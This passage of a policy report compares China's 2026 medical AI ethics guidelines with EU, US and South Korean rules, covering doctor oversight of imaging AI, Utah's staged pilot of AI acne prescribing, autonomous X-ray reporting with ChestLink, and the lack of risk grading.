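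The AI Act has a similar arrangement for changes that a maker sets out at its first assessment. But the EU also gives makers a reason to avoid improvements. Cooley explains that if a product is on the market before August 2028, its maker can keep selling the same type without meeting the new duties, unless the design changes significantly. A company might keep selling an old nodule detector because a better one would have to meet those duties.

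International principles on change control plans, cited in the European review, call for data that represent patients by age, sex, race and ethnicity. A team can't measure bias between ethnic groups without knowing patients' ethnicity, which is sensitive information, and clause 5.2 doesn't resolve this problem. The EU's 2026 regulation addresses it by giving more developers and users of AI a legal basis for processing such data to find and correct bias, if strictly necessary and under strict safeguards.

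In the EU and the United States, the maker and the device authorities are mainly responsible for monitoring a product after release, and the EU's AI Act adds duties for hospitals that use high-risk systems. Ethics committees do not normally take part. The Chinese guidelines give a role to an ethics committee that is independent of the maker, though the committee depends on others for its data.

### AI that acts without a doctor

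The sharpest contrast with clause 3.3 is a pilot in the US state of Utah. Since 5 October 2026, Nolla Health's AI has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). Nolla Health says this is a first for the United States. Utah already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions.

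The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, and physicians check its work in stages:

| Patients | Physician's check |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it is issued |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

The pilot concerns prescribing, not imaging, so the guidelines would not apply to it even in China. If they did, only the first stage would clearly satisfy clause 3.3, which requires a doctor to decide the treatment as well as the diagnosis.

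The numbers suit a low-risk treatment. If physicians find no serious error in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 cases without a serious error, that upper limit falls to about 0.6%. A nodule detector would need a much longer trial. In the earlier example, the model cleared 865 scans and missed a nodule in 10 of them. The first 100 cleared scans would have almost a one-in-three chance of containing no missed nodules.

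Some imaging products already work without a doctor reading every image. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. A clinic without an eye specialist can use the result to refer the patient or schedule another test in a year. In a study of 900 patients, the program correctly identified 87.4% of people with more than mild disease and 89.5% of people without it. Clause 3.3 might not rule out such a product in China, because the guidelines may not cover retinal photographs.

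The closest product to the nodule detector is the Lithuanian company Oxipit's ChestLink, which received European certification in 2022. It reports chest X-rays by itself when it is highly confident that they show nothing abnormal, and leaves the rest to radiologists. Oxipit said at the time that a hospital should first audit its past images, then run the program under supervision before letting it report alone. This resembles Utah's stages, with the sensible addition of a check on local data first.

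Although ChestLink is certified, it is unclear whether a European hospital may use it this way. EU radiation safety law requires a practitioner to take clinical responsibility for each X-ray, including the evaluation of the result. A hospital could argue that a radiologist who supervises the system meets this duty, but it should ask its national authority first. That argument is harder to make under China's guidelines because clause 3.3 requires a doctor to make the diagnosis using the individual patient's circumstances.

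Rules also vary within the United States. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and to tell patients they are using it. This binding rule is closer to clause 3.3 than to the Utah pilot.

### Which differences matter in practice?

The guidelines' statements of principle matter least in this comparison. In *基于国内外政策分析的医疗人工智能伦理风险治理研究*, Zhang Aiyi and Yu Zhongguang (2024) compared 30 policy documents from ten countries and international bodies. They found seven shared principles, including transparency, fairness, privacy and responsibility. China's 2026 guidelines contain versions of all seven.

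Even the doctor's role often differs more in wording than in daily work. China requires a doctor to decide, while the AI Act requires that a trained person be able to understand, override and stop the system. With an ordinary nodule detector, a radiologist reads the scan in Shanghai, Berlin and Chicago alike. The wording matters only when a hospital wants the model to clear scans without a radiologist. Clause 3.3 lacks one useful requirement found in the AI Act, that makers design high-risk systems so the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to trust the output too much.

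The Chinese guidelines go further than the EU and South Korean rules on informing patients. Clause 3.3 gives patients a right to know about AI and refuse it, although they could do little to enforce that right if a hospital ignored it. The EU AI Act's duty to inform people about high-risk systems applies to uses such as hiring and credit, but not to AI that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. South Korea requires suppliers to notify users, but the user of a nodule detector may be the hospital rather than the patient.

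Zhang and Yu found that countries differ most in how they grade risk. They describe five levels in a Chinese standardisation guide from 2023 and four in the AI Act, which automatically classes regulated medical AI as high-risk. Their paper dates the AI Act to 2018 instead of 2024, so its details need checking. But their advice that China should build a risk-assessment system for medical AI is sound, and the guidelines follow it only in part. The guidelines contain no risk levels, so the same requirements apply to a tool that measures a nodule and a model that decides whether a patient has cancer. An ethics committee would have to distinguish between them itself.

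Foreign scholars can also give a misleading picture of China. The European review describes China's AI regulations as comprehensive, with strict requirements for approving medical AI. That description fits the device regulator's rules better than the ethics guidelines. A foreign company entering China should prepare for device review first. A foreign university planning a joint study should start with consent, because clause 4.2 may prevent it from using scans that its own ethics committee would release.
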